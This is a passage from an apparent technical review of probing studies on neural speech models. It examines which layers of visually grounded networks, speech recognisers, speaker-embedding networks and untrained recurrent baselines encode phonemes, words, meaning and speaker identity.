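The first task was to predict the length of the utterance with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Adi and colleagues had found that the norm of averaged word vectors gives a cue to length, but here all the layer averages have the same norm. The probe still explained a high proportion of the variance. The best predictions came from layer 2 of the synthetic-speech network and layers 3 and 4 of the human-speech network. Predictions from the sentence vector were worse in both networks, probably because length does little to identify a picture.

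For synthetic speech, the number of time steps predicted length better than any layer did, as one would expect from a voice that always speaks at the same pace. For human speech, some layers were better predictors. People speak at different speeds, and some of the Flickr8K readers had forgotten to switch off the microphone, so the duration of a recording is a poor guide to how much someone said. Those layers must reflect something about the speech beyond its duration.

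Even the average input frame predicted length well for synthetic speech, though not for human speech. This may be because the synthesiser puts about the same amount of silence at the start and end of every recording, so silence takes up a larger share of short recordings and affects their average more.

In the word-presence task, an MLP probe predicted whether an utterance contained a given word, using a vector for the utterance and the MFCC features of the word, spoken synthetically. Chrupała and colleagues left out very common function words and used each word from a positive example in a negative example with another utterance, so the word alone was of little help in predicting the answer. This makes the design stricter than that of Adi and colleagues.

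Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 in layer 4 of the synthetic-speech network and at 0.65 in layer 3 of the human-speech network. The sentence vectors again scored lower than these layers.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.65 probably exaggerates how much better the first network recognises words. Its probe had about 40,000 training examples, while the second network's had about 8,000. The target word was synthetic in both cases, so the probe for human speech also had to match a word in the synthesiser's voice to a human utterance.

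Chrupała and colleagues treat word presence as a matter of form, but a probe could also predict it from meaning. If a vector encodes that the caption is about a dog, the probe can learn to connect this with the sound of "dog", even if the vector has kept nothing of that sound. This may be why word presence is predicted best from a higher layer of the synthetic-speech network than length is.

### Words that sound the same

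The synthesiser pronounces homonyms such as "sail" and "sale" the same way, so a probe cannot tell them apart by their sound. Chrupała and colleagues found 34 such pairs in the captions and trained a linear probe for each pair to identify which of the two words an utterance contained.

They scored the probes by relative error reduction. If one word accounts for 80 per cent of the cases, always choosing it gives an error rate of 20 per cent. A probe with an error rate of 5 per cent has removed three quarters of those errors and scores 0.75.

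The scores generally improved towards the top of the network, though they varied greatly between homophone pairs. Probes separated "sale" from "sail" and "pairs" from "pears" very accurately, but failed completely on "peaking" and "peeking". Nearly every "peaking" in the captions was a misspelling of "peeking", so the two rarely differed in meaning.

The probes must have relied on the rest of the caption. A caption with "sail" is likely to mention a boat or water too, and a vector that records those words is enough for a probe to answer correctly. The result shows that the subject of a caption is easier to read from the higher layers, but not that the network has assigned the right meaning to the ambiguous word. A bag of vectors made from the other words would have been a helpful baseline.

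Chrupała and colleagues also used pairs of sentences that people had rated for how closely related they were in meaning. They converted the sentences to synthetic speech and measured the cosine between the network's vectors for the two sentences in each pair. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, a review of such models, reports a correlation above 0.6 with the human ratings. This correlation rose up to layer 4 and fell at layer 5. The correlation with similarity in spelling also rose at first, then declined.

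Chrupała and colleagues suspected that layer 5 had become too specialised in MS COCO captions. On captions from that collection, the speech network's similarities did agree more with the text network's at each successive layer, up to the top one. But the text network had learned from the same pictures, so the agreement could come from what both networks learned about this collection. That makes it weaker evidence about meaning than human ratings would be.

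### Phonemes

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, looked for individual phonemes in the same network trained on synthetic speech. They used software to align 5,000 captions with their phonemes, averaged each layer's states over each phoneme's duration, and trained a linear probe to identify the phoneme from the average.

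Always choosing the most common phoneme gave an error rate of 89 per cent. Probes did much better using the input frames, and better still using the recurrent layers. Accuracy was highest at layers 1 and 2 and then declined, though probes could still identify many phonemes from layer 5. Part of the gain over the input may come from context, because a recurrent state also reflects earlier sounds. After /s/ and /t/, for example, an English speaker is much more likely to say /r/ than /g/.

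The ABX test needs no probe. Schatz and colleagues introduced it in 2013 to measure how well a set of vectors separates the sounds of a language. In the usual form, A might be a recording of "bat", B a recording of "bit", and X another recording of "bat". The vectors pass if X is closer to A than to B.

Alishahi and colleagues used a version of the ABX task that tests whether a phoneme's vector stays similar when its neighbours change. In one example, A is "be", B is "me" and X is "my". "Me" and "my" share the consonant /m/, while "be" and "my" have no phoneme in common, so the vector for "my" should be closer to the one for "me" than to the one for "be". This is hard because the sound of a consonant depends on the vowel that follows. Experiments in the 1960s found that people hear the same /d/ in /di/ and /du/ but notice a difference when they hear the two consonants on their own.

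The test result depends on how much the consonant changes the vector. Suppose a vector has one component for the consonant (0 for /b/, 1 for /m/) and another for the vowel (0 for the vowel of "be", 1 for the vowel of "my"). Then "be" is (0, 0), "me" is (1, 0) and "my" is (1, 1). The distance from "my" is 1 to "me" and about 1.41 to "be", so "my" is correctly matched with "me", which has the same consonant. If the consonant component only ranged from 0 to 0.1, the distances would be 1 and about 1.005, and a little acoustic variation could reverse the result.

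The full test had 34,288 triples of syllables. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Vectors from | ABX accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input frames (MFCCs) | 0.72 |
| Convolution | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Final sentence vector | 0.67 |

The ABX results agree with the probe's in favouring layers 1 and 2, which is reassuring because the methods are so different. ABX is the stricter test, since it measures how much phonemes influence the distances between vectors, while the probe only requires that phonemes can be read from them. A vector could record /m/ perfectly in one of its 512 components and still fail the ABX test if the others varied for unrelated reasons.

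The final vector scored 0.67, lower than the raw input, perhaps partly because the test used single syllables such as "be". The network was trained on whole captions, and it is hard to say what its pooling step should do with such a short input.

When both phonemes came from the same class, unlike /b/ and /m/ in the example, vowels were the easiest to tell apart, but their accuracy also fell the most in the higher layers. Accuracy for fricatives such as /f/ and /s/ started low and peaked around layer 2. Alishahi and colleagues also grouped the phonemes by the distances between their vectors in layer 1. The groups broadly matched the classes that linguists use, although some vowels spoken with rounded lips ended up near /b/ and /g/.

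### Synonyms and the pooling step

The synonym test reverses the homonym test, since synonyms differ in sound but hardly in meaning. A probe should easily identify which of two synonyms the speaker used if the vector has kept the sound of the word, but the task should be difficult if the vector has kept only the meaning.

Alishahi and colleagues chose 25 synonym pairs, 21 of them nouns. For each pair they collected captions containing either word and synthesised every caption twice, once with each synonym. Every caption with "sofa", for example, also appears with "couch", so the probe can't use the rest of the caption to tell the two words apart. This controls for context much more tightly than the homonym test does.

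A linear probe made few errors on any of the five recurrent layers, but its error rate was much higher on the final sentence vector. The sounds of the words could therefore still be decoded from the top recurrent layer, and most of the loss occurred in the pooling step that followed.

The vector for layer 5 and the final sentence vector both pool the same states by averaging them. The first gives every time step equal weight, and the second uses learned weights. Scaling does not change the direction of either vector, so anything the final vector has lost must be due to how the learned weights are distributed over time. For example, a word that takes up a tenth of a caption makes up a tenth of the plain average. If the learned weights give its time steps only 1 per cent of the total, its contribution is ten times smaller.

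Räsänen describes a study in which Havard and colleagues examined where such weights fall. A network trained on English captions attended mainly to nouns, and rarely to adjectives, prepositions or words like "the". A network trained on Japanese also attended to the particle "ga", which marks the subject of a sentence. This explains how pooling might drop the minor words, but most of the synonyms were nouns, which should have received plenty of weight. Perhaps the weights concentrate on the few moments when the network has identified the object and its states for "sofa" and "couch" are most alike, but the synonym test alone cannot confirm this.

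Alishahi and colleagues were surprised at how much information about sound survived up to layer 5. One simple explanation is that the network adds each layer's input to its output, so what layer 2 computes about phonemes reaches the top unless a later layer cancels it. The loss puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to cancel information that the pooling step can leave out.

Together, the two studies show that form is clearest in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones, with a large overlap. Information about phonemes peaks in layers 1 and 2, utterance length in layer 2 and word presence in layer 4, while homonyms become easier to tell apart towards the top. Pooling causes the sharpest loss of form. However, all these figures come from a single trained network, so the second study examines the first result more closely rather than independently replicating it.

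### Human voices

A single synthetic voice makes controlled tests possible, such as changing one word of a caption while keeping everything else the same. It also removes much of the difficulty of speech, because a network trained on only one voice doesn't have to learn that different speakers' versions of a vowel count as the same sound. Alishahi and colleagues acknowledged this limit and said the available collections of human speech with pictures were too small to train such models reliably.

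In *Language learning using Speech to Image retrieval*, Merkx, Frank and Ernestus (2019) applied a network with three GRU layers that read in both directions, and a pooling step with separate weights for each component, to the human speech in Flickr8K. With MFCC input, it put the right picture in the top ten for 37.6 per cent of captions, up from 25.3 per cent for the 2017 model.

They also trained linear probes to detect 460 words, mostly nouns and verbs. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that an utterance containing a word gets a higher score for that word than an utterance without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The input, after passing through an untrained GRU layer, scored 0.54. The trained layers scored 0.68, 0.80 and 0.75 from bottom to top, and the sentence vector scored 0.75.

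Predictions of word presence were again most accurate below the top layer, but this time pooling did not reduce their accuracy. This is consistent with the synonym result, since a vector can encode that someone mentioned a dog without encoding the sounds of the word. Pooling may also have preserved more information here because it weighted each component separately, while the 2017 model used a single weight per time step.

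In *Can phones, syllables, and words emerge as side-products of cross-situational audiovisual learning?* (2021), Khorrami and Räsänen compared human and synthetic speech more directly, using both recurrent and convolutional encoders. They found that information about phonemes was most prominent in the early layers, syllables in the middle layers and words in the deeper layers. The results were similar for both kinds of speech, and also held for recordings of people talking to infants, which were not in the training data.

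It is not settled that phonemes are encoded best in the lower layers. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, found them best encoded in the top two of four recurrent layers of a network trained on Flickr8K. A probe on single time steps did nearly as well when that network had random weights. The 2017 network for human speech also encoded length and words best in its third and fourth layers. A network trained on few and noisy examples may need more layers to extract the same form, so the finding that phonemes are encoded low in the network may apply better to well-trained models with clean input than to picture-grounded speech models in general.

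Training a network to match speech with pictures also seems to reduce the information it keeps about the speaker. *Symbolic inductive bias for visually grounded learning of spoken language* (2018) cites an analysis by Drexler and Glass, who found that such a network's vectors contain more linguistic information and less speaker information than its acoustic input.

*Learning Hierarchical Discrete Linguistic Units from Visually-Grounded Speech* (2019) gives selected examples of how one layer can follow sounds while the next follows whole words. Both layers replace their vectors with numbered codes from a fixed list. For the word "train" in two different captions, the higher layer produced the same pair of codes, 680 and 248. The lower layer produced a longer sequence beginning with 358 and 306. These two codes also appeared at the start of "trees", which begins with the same /tr/ sound, but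 the higher layer used quite different codes for "trees".

### Transformers trained on pictures

Later picture-grounded models mostly use transformers. *Fast-Slow Transformer for Visually Grounding Speech* (2021) introduced FaST-VGS. The vectors that did best on a phonetic ABX test came from an earlier part of the network than those that did best on a test of word meaning. On the ABX test, FaST-VGS beat an earlier picture-grounded model but not the best models trained on speech alone. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) found that phonetic and word information in FaST-VGS and its successor, FaST-VGS+, peaked in the intermediate layers and fell in the highest ones. Information about form therefore rises and then falls across the layers of non-recurrent networks too.

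It is less certain that training with pictures makes a network encode more meaning. The 2017 studies compared layers of one network with each other and with its input, so they cannot show whether a network trained on speech alone would encode less meaning. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) could compare networks trained with and without pictures, because FaST-VGS+ started as a copy of wav2vec2, a transformer trained only on speech, before further training with pictures.

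The further training made different recordings of the same word much more alike. It did not do the same for synonyms, which became slightly less alike in the later layers. Sauter and colleagues also took 117 spoken words from nine groups, such as musical instruments and emotions, and looked for the projection of each layer that best separated the groups. They scored the separation with a coefficient that is higher when words lie closer to their own group than to others. For groups of concrete words, the best layer of wav2vec2 scored 0.50 and the best layer of FaST-VGS+ scored 0.21. Text models showed the opposite effect. BERT, a text transformer, scored 0.52, and a version trained with pictures scored 0.62.

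With 117 words and 768 components per vector, a fitted projection can separate almost any set of groups, so the scores alone mean little. The drop between two networks tested in the same way is stronger evidence, but it does not directly overturn the 2017 results. Sauter and colleagues tested single words, averaged over time, while the homonym and synonym tests used whole captions, and the synonym result depended on the learned pooling step. FaST-VGS+ was also trained to predict hidden stretches of speech, which favours keeping details of sound that could be lost under a purely picture-based loss.

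The words such a network learns depend on what its pictures show. Räsänen describes a 2023 study in which Merkx and colleagues used isolated words to test a network trained on human speech. The network had learned to distinguish singular from plural nouns, a difference usually visible in a photograph. It had not learned verbs well, probably because a still picture gives little evidence of an action.

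## Where do speech recognition networks keep and lose the sounds of speech?

A speech recogniser learns from transcripts that give the words but not the sounds. To write "bought", for example, a network has to learn that the "g" is silent. *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Belinkov and Glass, 2017) tests whether a recurrent recogniser trained only on letters represents individual sounds, and in which layers.

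### One frame at a time

Most of the tests described so far gave the probe one vector for a whole sentence or utterance. Belinkov and Glass gave it the output of one layer at one time step and used it to predict the sound at that moment. This requires labels with times, which they took from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences in which annotators marked the start and end of every phone. A phone is a sound as someone actually pronounces it. TIMIT's labels distinguish 60 phones, while English has about 40 phonemes.

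The 3,696 training utterances provide 988,012 frames as examples, but neighbouring frames are so similar that the full set is equivalent to far fewer independent examples.

A low score from a probe on a single time step is also weaker evidence that information is missing than a low score on a sentence vector, because a recurrent layer may hold the information about a sound a few steps after the sound occurred. Some properties, such as who is speaking, are spread over the whole utterance, so researchers usually pool the states before probing for them. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała and colleagues tested the same networks both ways. One probe predicted the phoneme at a single time step, and another used a pooled vector to predict which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance. The pooled test needs no time labels, but it can't show when a sound occurred.

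### Training on letters without times

The recogniser in the 2017 study was Baidu's DeepSpeech2. At every time step it gives a probability to each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter. To produce the text, software merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks, so "cc–aa–t" (where "–" is the blank) becomes "cat". A blank between the two l's of "hello" keeps them from merging.

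The transcript does not show at which step each letter belongs. The training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), deals with this by accepting every possible timing. With three time steps, the word "at" can come out in five ways: "aat", "att", "–at", "a–t" and "at–". CTC multiplies the probabilities of the symbols along each such path, adds up the results for all the paths, and takes the negative logarithm:

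L = −log Σ(π) p(1, π(1)) · p(2, π(2)) · … · p(T, π(T))

Here π is a path that reduces to the right transcript, and p(t, π(t)) is the probability of its symbol at step t. Training lowers L, which makes the correct text more probable. The network can do this without outputting each letter when it is spoken, and without having a state that identifies the current sound.

### Phones through the layers

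DeepSpeech2 has two convolutional layers followed by seven recurrent layers of 1,760 units, which read in both directions and have no gates. Belinkov and Glass also tested a lighter version with five LSTM layers of 600 units. Both were trained on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of read English. The probe was an MLP with 500 hidden units. A linear probe scored lower but gave similar trends across the layers.

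Always answering "s", the most common phone, would be right for 7.25 per cent of frames, and every layer did better than that. Accuracy rose from the input spectrogram to the first convolutional layer, then fell sharply at the second. It rose again through the recurrent layers to 33.67 per cent at the fifth, then declined in the last two. The light version showed the same pattern and peaked at 37.77 per cent in its third LSTM layer.

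The recovery was incomplete, since the lowest layers gave the best results overall. For most classes of sound, a probe did worse with the fifth recurrent layer than with the raw spectrogram. The main exception was affricates, such as the "ch" in "church". An affricate begins like a /t/ and ends like "sh", so a single frame shows only part of it, while a recurrent state can combine the parts.

Belinkov and Glass also grouped the phones into six broad classes, including vowels, nasals and stops. The input and the first convolutional layer again gave the best results, though one might expect higher layers to do better on such abstract categories.

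### What time resolution explains

Each convolutional layer moves forward two positions at a time, so the spacing between vectors grows from 10 milliseconds to 20 and then 40. This leaves the probe with 233,916 training examples after the second convolution, less than a quarter of the original number. Each vector also covers more sound. Judging by the sizes of the layers, the filters span 11 positions in time, so a vector draws on 120 milliseconds of audio after the first convolution and 320 after the second, which is long enough for several phones. (The paper gives the filters' durations as 41 and 21 positions, but its layer sizes are only possible if those numbers refer to frequency.)

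To measure the effect of low resolution, Belinkov and Glass ran the trained network again with the convolutions moving one position at a time. Accuracy dipped less in the early recurrent layers and fell less at the top, but it still dropped sharply at the second convolution. Low resolution therefore explains only part of the lost accuracy. The test is also imperfect, because the second convolution had learned to combine positions 20 milliseconds apart and now received positions 10 milliseconds apart.

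At the normal resolution, the network output a blank at only 5 per cent of steps, and phones were easiest to identify at those steps. With four times as many steps for the same letters, more than half of the outputs were blanks, and phones were harder to identify at the blank steps than at the others.

Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points when the probe also received the neighbouring vectors, so the information about a phone extends beyond a single step. The pattern across layers stayed much the same, though accuracy fell slightly less in the top layers.

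### Why the better recogniser scored lower

DeepSpeech2 got 12 per cent of words wrong on a LibriSpeech test and its light version got 15 per cent wrong, but phones were easier to predict from the light version's recurrent layers. In the convolutional layers, DeepSpeech2 was ahead by about 1 point at the first layer and 4 at the second.

Belinkov and Glass suggest that the deeper network divides the work differently, with its lower layers mainly representing sounds and its upper layers modelling sequences of letters. This is plausible, because a recogniser must output the right letters and doesn't need phone labels once it has identified the word. But the two networks also differ in the type and number of their recurrent units, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth. The comparison does show that phone accuracy in the recurrent layers is a poor measure of how good a recogniser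 is.

### Arabic, English and letters

Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the test with two recognisers, each with five LSTM layers. One was trained on LibriSpeech and the other on 700 hours of Arabic television. Software aligned the recordings with their phonemes, so the labels were less precise than TIMIT's. In both languages, accuracy rose at the first convolution, fell at the second, then rose through the LSTM layers until the last, where it fell again.

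They also tested how well probes could identify where and how the speaker forms each sound. The curves for similar groups of sounds in the two languages had correlations of up to 0.98. Each correlation covers only about eight layers, and nearly all the curves have the same dip and climb, so the high values are less striking than they look.

To test whether information about spelling replaces information about sounds in the last layer, they trained probes to predict the letter aligned with each frame. From the second-last layer to the last, phoneme accuracy fell by a relative 5.5 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the dataset, and letter accuracy by 4.4 to 10.6 per cent. The smaller fall for letters indicates a slight shift from sound to spelling, but because letters also become harder to predict, this shift explains little of the drop in phoneme accuracy.

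Another possible explanation for the drop at the last layer was that this layer holds information about more distant sounds. Probes could predict the phoneme up to three places back with only moderately lower accuracy, so a state retains some information about several earlier sounds. They did much worse at predicting even the next phoneme, as expected of LSTMs that read in one direction. But accuracy usually fell at the last layer for distant phonemes too, so this didn't explain the drop either.

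The drop in phone accuracy may depend partly on the recordings. Prasad and Jyothi (2020), in *How Accents Confound*, tested a DeepSpeech2 network with five LSTM layers on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Phone accuracy rose through the last layer, but the drop reappeared when they ran the same network on TIMIT. Phones occur in different proportions in the two collections, but matching the proportions made no significant difference. Common Voice is much noisier, and context may help the upper layers more in noisy recordings.

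Prasad and Jyothi also measured which parts of the input most influenced each state. At the second recurrent layer, the phone being spoken had the most influence for about 70 per cent of phones, but by the fourth layer this fell to about 45 per cent. Information about a sound thus spreads to other time steps, and a probe that reads one step at a time will miss some of it.

### Hearing what a layer retains

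A recogniser should write the same words whoever says them, so discarding the speaker's voice should help it. Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) made this audible in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?* by training a small network to rebuild each frame of the original spectrogram from a layer's output at that frame, then converting the result back into sound.

They then tested the rebuilt speech with a speaker-verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. The score is the equal error rate, the error rate when the system is set to make wrong matches and wrong rejections equally often. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the system scored 3.34 per cent on the original recordings. These are the results for a recogniser with four convolutional and five LSTM layers, trained on speech with added noise:

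| Speech rebuilt from | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 4.4% |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 7.2% |
| First LSTM layer | 16.5% |
| Third LSTM layer | 30.0% |
| Fifth LSTM layer | 48.1% |

By the last layer, the system could hardly distinguish the speakers. In a small listening test, people also found it much harder to match voices after the first LSTM layer.

Background noise faded earlier. In one example, piano music was still visible in the spectrogram rebuilt from the first LSTM layer of a recogniser trained on clean speech, but it had mostly disappeared in the one rebuilt from a recogniser trained with noise. Removing noise can also make the voice clearer. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the error rate at that layer was 31.5 per cent for the recogniser trained with noise and 37.7 per cent for the one trained on clean speech.

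The reconstructions probably exaggerate how much the upper layers lose. The rebuilding network worked on one frame at a time, so it could not combine faint traces of a voice from across the utterance. It was also trained to minimise the average error, which favours output close to an average voice when the speaker's own voice is hard to recover. The experiment shows that the speaker becomes much harder to recover from single frames, but not that the upper layers have discarded the voice.

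Accent shows a different pattern across the layers. Prasad and Jyothi trained a classifier on each layer's output to tell apart seven English accents, using largely the same sentences for each accent so that the classifier could not rely much on the words. Accuracy peaked at about 33 per cent in the first recurrent layer, compared with 14 per cent for guessing, and was lowest in the last. The classifier did better on the first recurrent layer than on the convolutional layer below it. Since all the recurrent layer's input comes from that layer, it must have made the accent easier to detect without adding any information about it.

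Although the recogniser lost information about speakers' accents, it still got 49.1 per cent of words wrong for Indian speakers, compared with 20.4 per cent for Americans. Phones in Indian speech remained harder to identify even in the last layer.

### Vectors made to identify the speaker

Speaker-recognition networks have the opposite objective, which is to discard the words and keep the voice. In *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025, first presented in 2017), Wang, Qian and Yu applied the tests of Adi and colleagues to three kinds of speaker vector, one of which was the last state of an LSTM. This vector was the worst of the three for distinguishing 106 new speakers, but almost perfect for identifying which of 30 sentences they had spoken, because Wang and colleagues had also trained the LSTM to recognise those sentences. They did this because they had too few utterances to train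 it on speaker labels alone.

The LSTM also scored nearly 100 per cent on a test of order. Wang and colleagues joined two utterances and used a probe to predict which came first from the vectors of the joined recording and of each part. They credit the recurrent structure, but forgetting could produce the same result. If the LSTM's last state mostly reflects its most recent input, the vector for the joined recording will be closer to that of the second part, and the probe can identify the order from that similarity alone.

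Training only on speaker labels does not seem to remove the words completely. Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, tested a non-recurrent network that had learned to distinguish 5,994 speakers. A probe identified ten common phrases from the network's 512-component vectors with an F1 score of 0.80. That score may be too high. Their data held four versions of every recording, three of them with added noise, music or speech, and they used 90 per cent of the data for training. If they split the data at random, nearly every test recording had another version in the training set, and the probe could have recognised the recording instead of the phrase. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) also reports high accuracy on words for newer speaker vectors.

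### Does the pattern hold in current models?

Most speech models are now transformers, and researchers usually say that these represent sounds most clearly in their middle layers. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) summarises earlier findings on wav2vec2 and on Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, in roughly this way, but direct comparisons show a less consistent pattern.

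Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, ran linear probes on 24 speech encoders. On average, phonemes were easiest to decode 49 per cent of the way up in transformers and 21 per cent of the way up in conformers, which add a convolution to every block. Roll and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture. However, 12 of their 17 transformers are versions of Whisper, whose average peak is at 57 per cent. Three of the other five peak in the first 16 per cent of their depth, earlier than the average conformer. Two successive versions of Whisper's large model peak at 25 and 80 per cent. Training probably matters at least as much as architecture.

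The probe matters too. Roll and colleagues put the peak for Whisper-small at 54 per cent of its depth. Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, put it at 83 per cent, using a probe trained with CTC to output whole phoneme sequences. They used recordings of dysarthric speech, which is affected by a motor disorder, so the probe is not the only difference between the studies.

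Muller and Roberts also found that a decline in the top layers can come largely from training the probe on too little data. Whisper-small's phoneme error rose by 6.56 points from its best layer to its last when the probe was trained on 6,200 utterances, but by only 2.07 points with 33,617. The earlier results on recurrent networks therefore call for caution, because the probes for the upper layers of DeepSpeech2 had far fewer examples than the probe for the input. A shortage of data can't explain a decline from one recurrent layer to the next, though, because those probes had the same number of examples.

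Time resolution also remains a problem. Qwen3-ASR, a recent recogniser, produces one vector for about every 77 milliseconds. In the Mandarin recordings, 49.4 per cent of phones were shorter than that, so one vector often has to represent more than one sound.

The clearest recent parallel to the recurrent recognisers is Google's Gemma-4-12B, a language model with no separate speech encoder. A single linear step converts each 40 milliseconds of sound into a vector, which the model's 48 transformer layers then process. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, tested every layer on TIMIT. The F1 score, averaged over 57 phones, was 0.04 before the first layer, 0.65 at layer 11, 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at the end. Phones become easier to identify and then harder, as in DeepSpeech2, but the drop is much steeper.

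The speaker's identity faded even more completely. A linear probe on the average of each utterance's vectors identified the speaker correctly 99.7 per cent of the time at layer 6, 1.6 per cent at layer 24 and 0.4 per cent at the last layer; guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. But the speaker's gender could still be predicted almost perfectly from the last layer.

Whisper's encoder also retains broad properties of the voice in its upper layers. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) averaged the states of each of the encoder's 32 layers over time and trained linear probes on the averages. The probes were most accurate at layer 22 for distinguishing four accents (97.0 per cent), at layer 25 for gender (94.6 per cent) and at layer 27 for telling clean recordings from difficult ones (90.0 per cent).

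This need not contradict Li and colleagues, who heard voices and noise disappear in reconstructions from higher layers. A pooled vector can reveal a faint, constant trace that a single frame does not, and telling men from women requires far less detail than telling one person from another. The recurrent recognisers may therefore also have kept the speaker's gender in their upper layers, but neither the reconstructions nor the accent classifier tested for it.

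## How much can be read from a network before any training?

A recurrent network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its states still depend on its input. If a probe predicts a property equally well from an untrained network and a trained one, training can't explain the score. An untrained network is therefore the most direct baseline for testing what a network has learned.

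### Echo state networks

Engineers also use random recurrent networks on purpose. *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced a learning procedure that keeps the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trains only the output weights, which form a simple readout of the network's states. Probing an untrained encoder uses the same arrangement, since only the probe is trained.

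Take the plain update from the start of this reference, h(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1)), with random W and U. As long as the values stay small, tanh hardly changes them, and the state is roughly

h(t) ≈ W x(t) + U W x(t−1) + U U W x(t−2) + …

The latest word passes through the input weights W, the word before it through W and then the recurrent weights U, and the one before that through W and then U twice. "Dog" therefore adds a different pattern to the state depending on how many steps ago the network read it. The patterns are random but fixed, so a probe with enough examples can learn that one means "dog just now" and another means "dog one word ago". The state contains the previous word even without training because each state feeds into the next.

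The effect of older words on the network's state fades. *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (Gallicchio and Scardapane, 2020) describes the condition that engineers want such a network to meet, the echo state property. If the same network starts from two different states and reads the same inputs, the difference between its two states must shrink towards zero. One way to guarantee this is to scale U so that it shortens every vector it multiplies. If U leaves at most 0.8 of a vector's length, each shared word cuts the distance between the two states to at most 0.8 of its previous value, and after ten shared words at most 11 per cent remains. Two sentences with the same last ten words therefore end in nearly the same state, however differently they began.

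A random recurrent network sorts its inputs by their endings before any training. Gallicchio and Scardapane think this partly explains why these networks do surprisingly well on many tasks and why some other tasks are hard for them.

### An untrained LSTM on the ten tasks

Conneau and colleagues included an untrained bidirectional LSTM in their 2018 comparison. Its weights were random, but it received the same pretrained word vectors as the trained encoders. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) ran the same ten tasks on their own random LSTM, with larger sentence vectors and different word vectors. Both networks used max pooling. The bag of vectors in the table comes from the 2018 paper.

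| Task | Bag of vectors | Untrained LSTM, 2018 | Untrained LSTM, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 66.6 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Word content | 91.6 | 88.8 | 94.1 |
| Swapped words | 50.8 | 70.6 | 55.2 |
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 35.6 |
| Top constituents | 68.1 | 71.8 | 76.2 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Subject number | 82.1 | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| Object number | 79.8 | 81.9 | 79.5 |
| Replaced word | 54.2 | 73.3 | 49.7 |
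| Inverted clauses | 54.8 | 68.3 | 63.1 |

On word content, tense and number, the untrained LSTMs score about the same as the bag of vectors, so the word vectors alone can account for these results. The untrained LSTMs do better on inverted clauses, where the bag of vectors is close to guessing. Conneau and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to a form of position information that comes from multiplying word vectors by a random recurrent matrix.

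That explanation does not work for the replaced-word task, because the replacement can be anywhere in the sentence and its position does not indicate whether it fits. Conneau and colleagues found the 73.3 per cent result puzzling and suggested that some other bias of the architecture was responsible. They compared the untrained network with people on some of the same sentences. The network's probe labelled 83 per cent of these sentences as altered, though only 52 per cent were, and the researchers could see no clear reason for its mistakes.

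Other studies have not reproduced the score. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM got 49.7 per cent on the same data, which is no better than guessing. In Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, eleven kinds of sentence vector scored between 53.3 and 59.2 per cent, including 55.8 for InferSent, a trained bidirectional LSTM with max pooling. The choice of probe can't explain the gap, because a linear probe like Wieting and Kiela's gave Conneau and colleagues 73.0 per cent.

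A possible cause is padding. Software processes sentences in batches and adds zeros to the shorter ones so that all sentences in a batch have the same length. If max pooling includes these zeros, any component whose real values are all negative becomes zero, and the padded sentences get recognisable vectors. The usual evaluation software sorted the sentences by length first, and Wieting and Kiela found that padding then fell unevenly on the classes. In a set of film reviews, it affected 23 per cent of the sentences, and 91 per cent of those were positive. Accuracy on film and product reviews dropped clearly when the researchers broke up the sorted order. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* reported scores obtained by pooling over padding in this way.

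Wieting and Kiela did not check the replaced-word task for this fault, so the link to the 73.3 per cent is a conjecture, but it would fit several details. The untrained LSTM with last-state pooling, which takes no maximum, scored only 51.1 per cent. With max pooling, training on reconstruction, translation, parse trees or the next sentence made almost no difference, and these encoders all scored between 73.2 and 73.6 per cent. A probe that could recognise some of the intact sentences by their padding would also label nearly everything else as altered.

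Whatever the cause, the 73.3 per cent score is not good evidence that a random LSTM can detect a word that doesn't fit. The replaced-word scores of the trained max-pooled encoders in that study are probably also poor measures of how well they encode meaning. The untrained scores on swapped words and tree depth, which are 15 and 11 points higher in 2018 than in 2019, may be unreliable too.

### Random encoders on practical tasks

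Wieting and Kiela were mainly interested in practical tasks, such as judging sentiment. They tested three random encoders with 4,096 components each. The simplest multiplied every word vector by a matrix of random numbers and pooled the results. The other two were the random LSTM and an echo state network.

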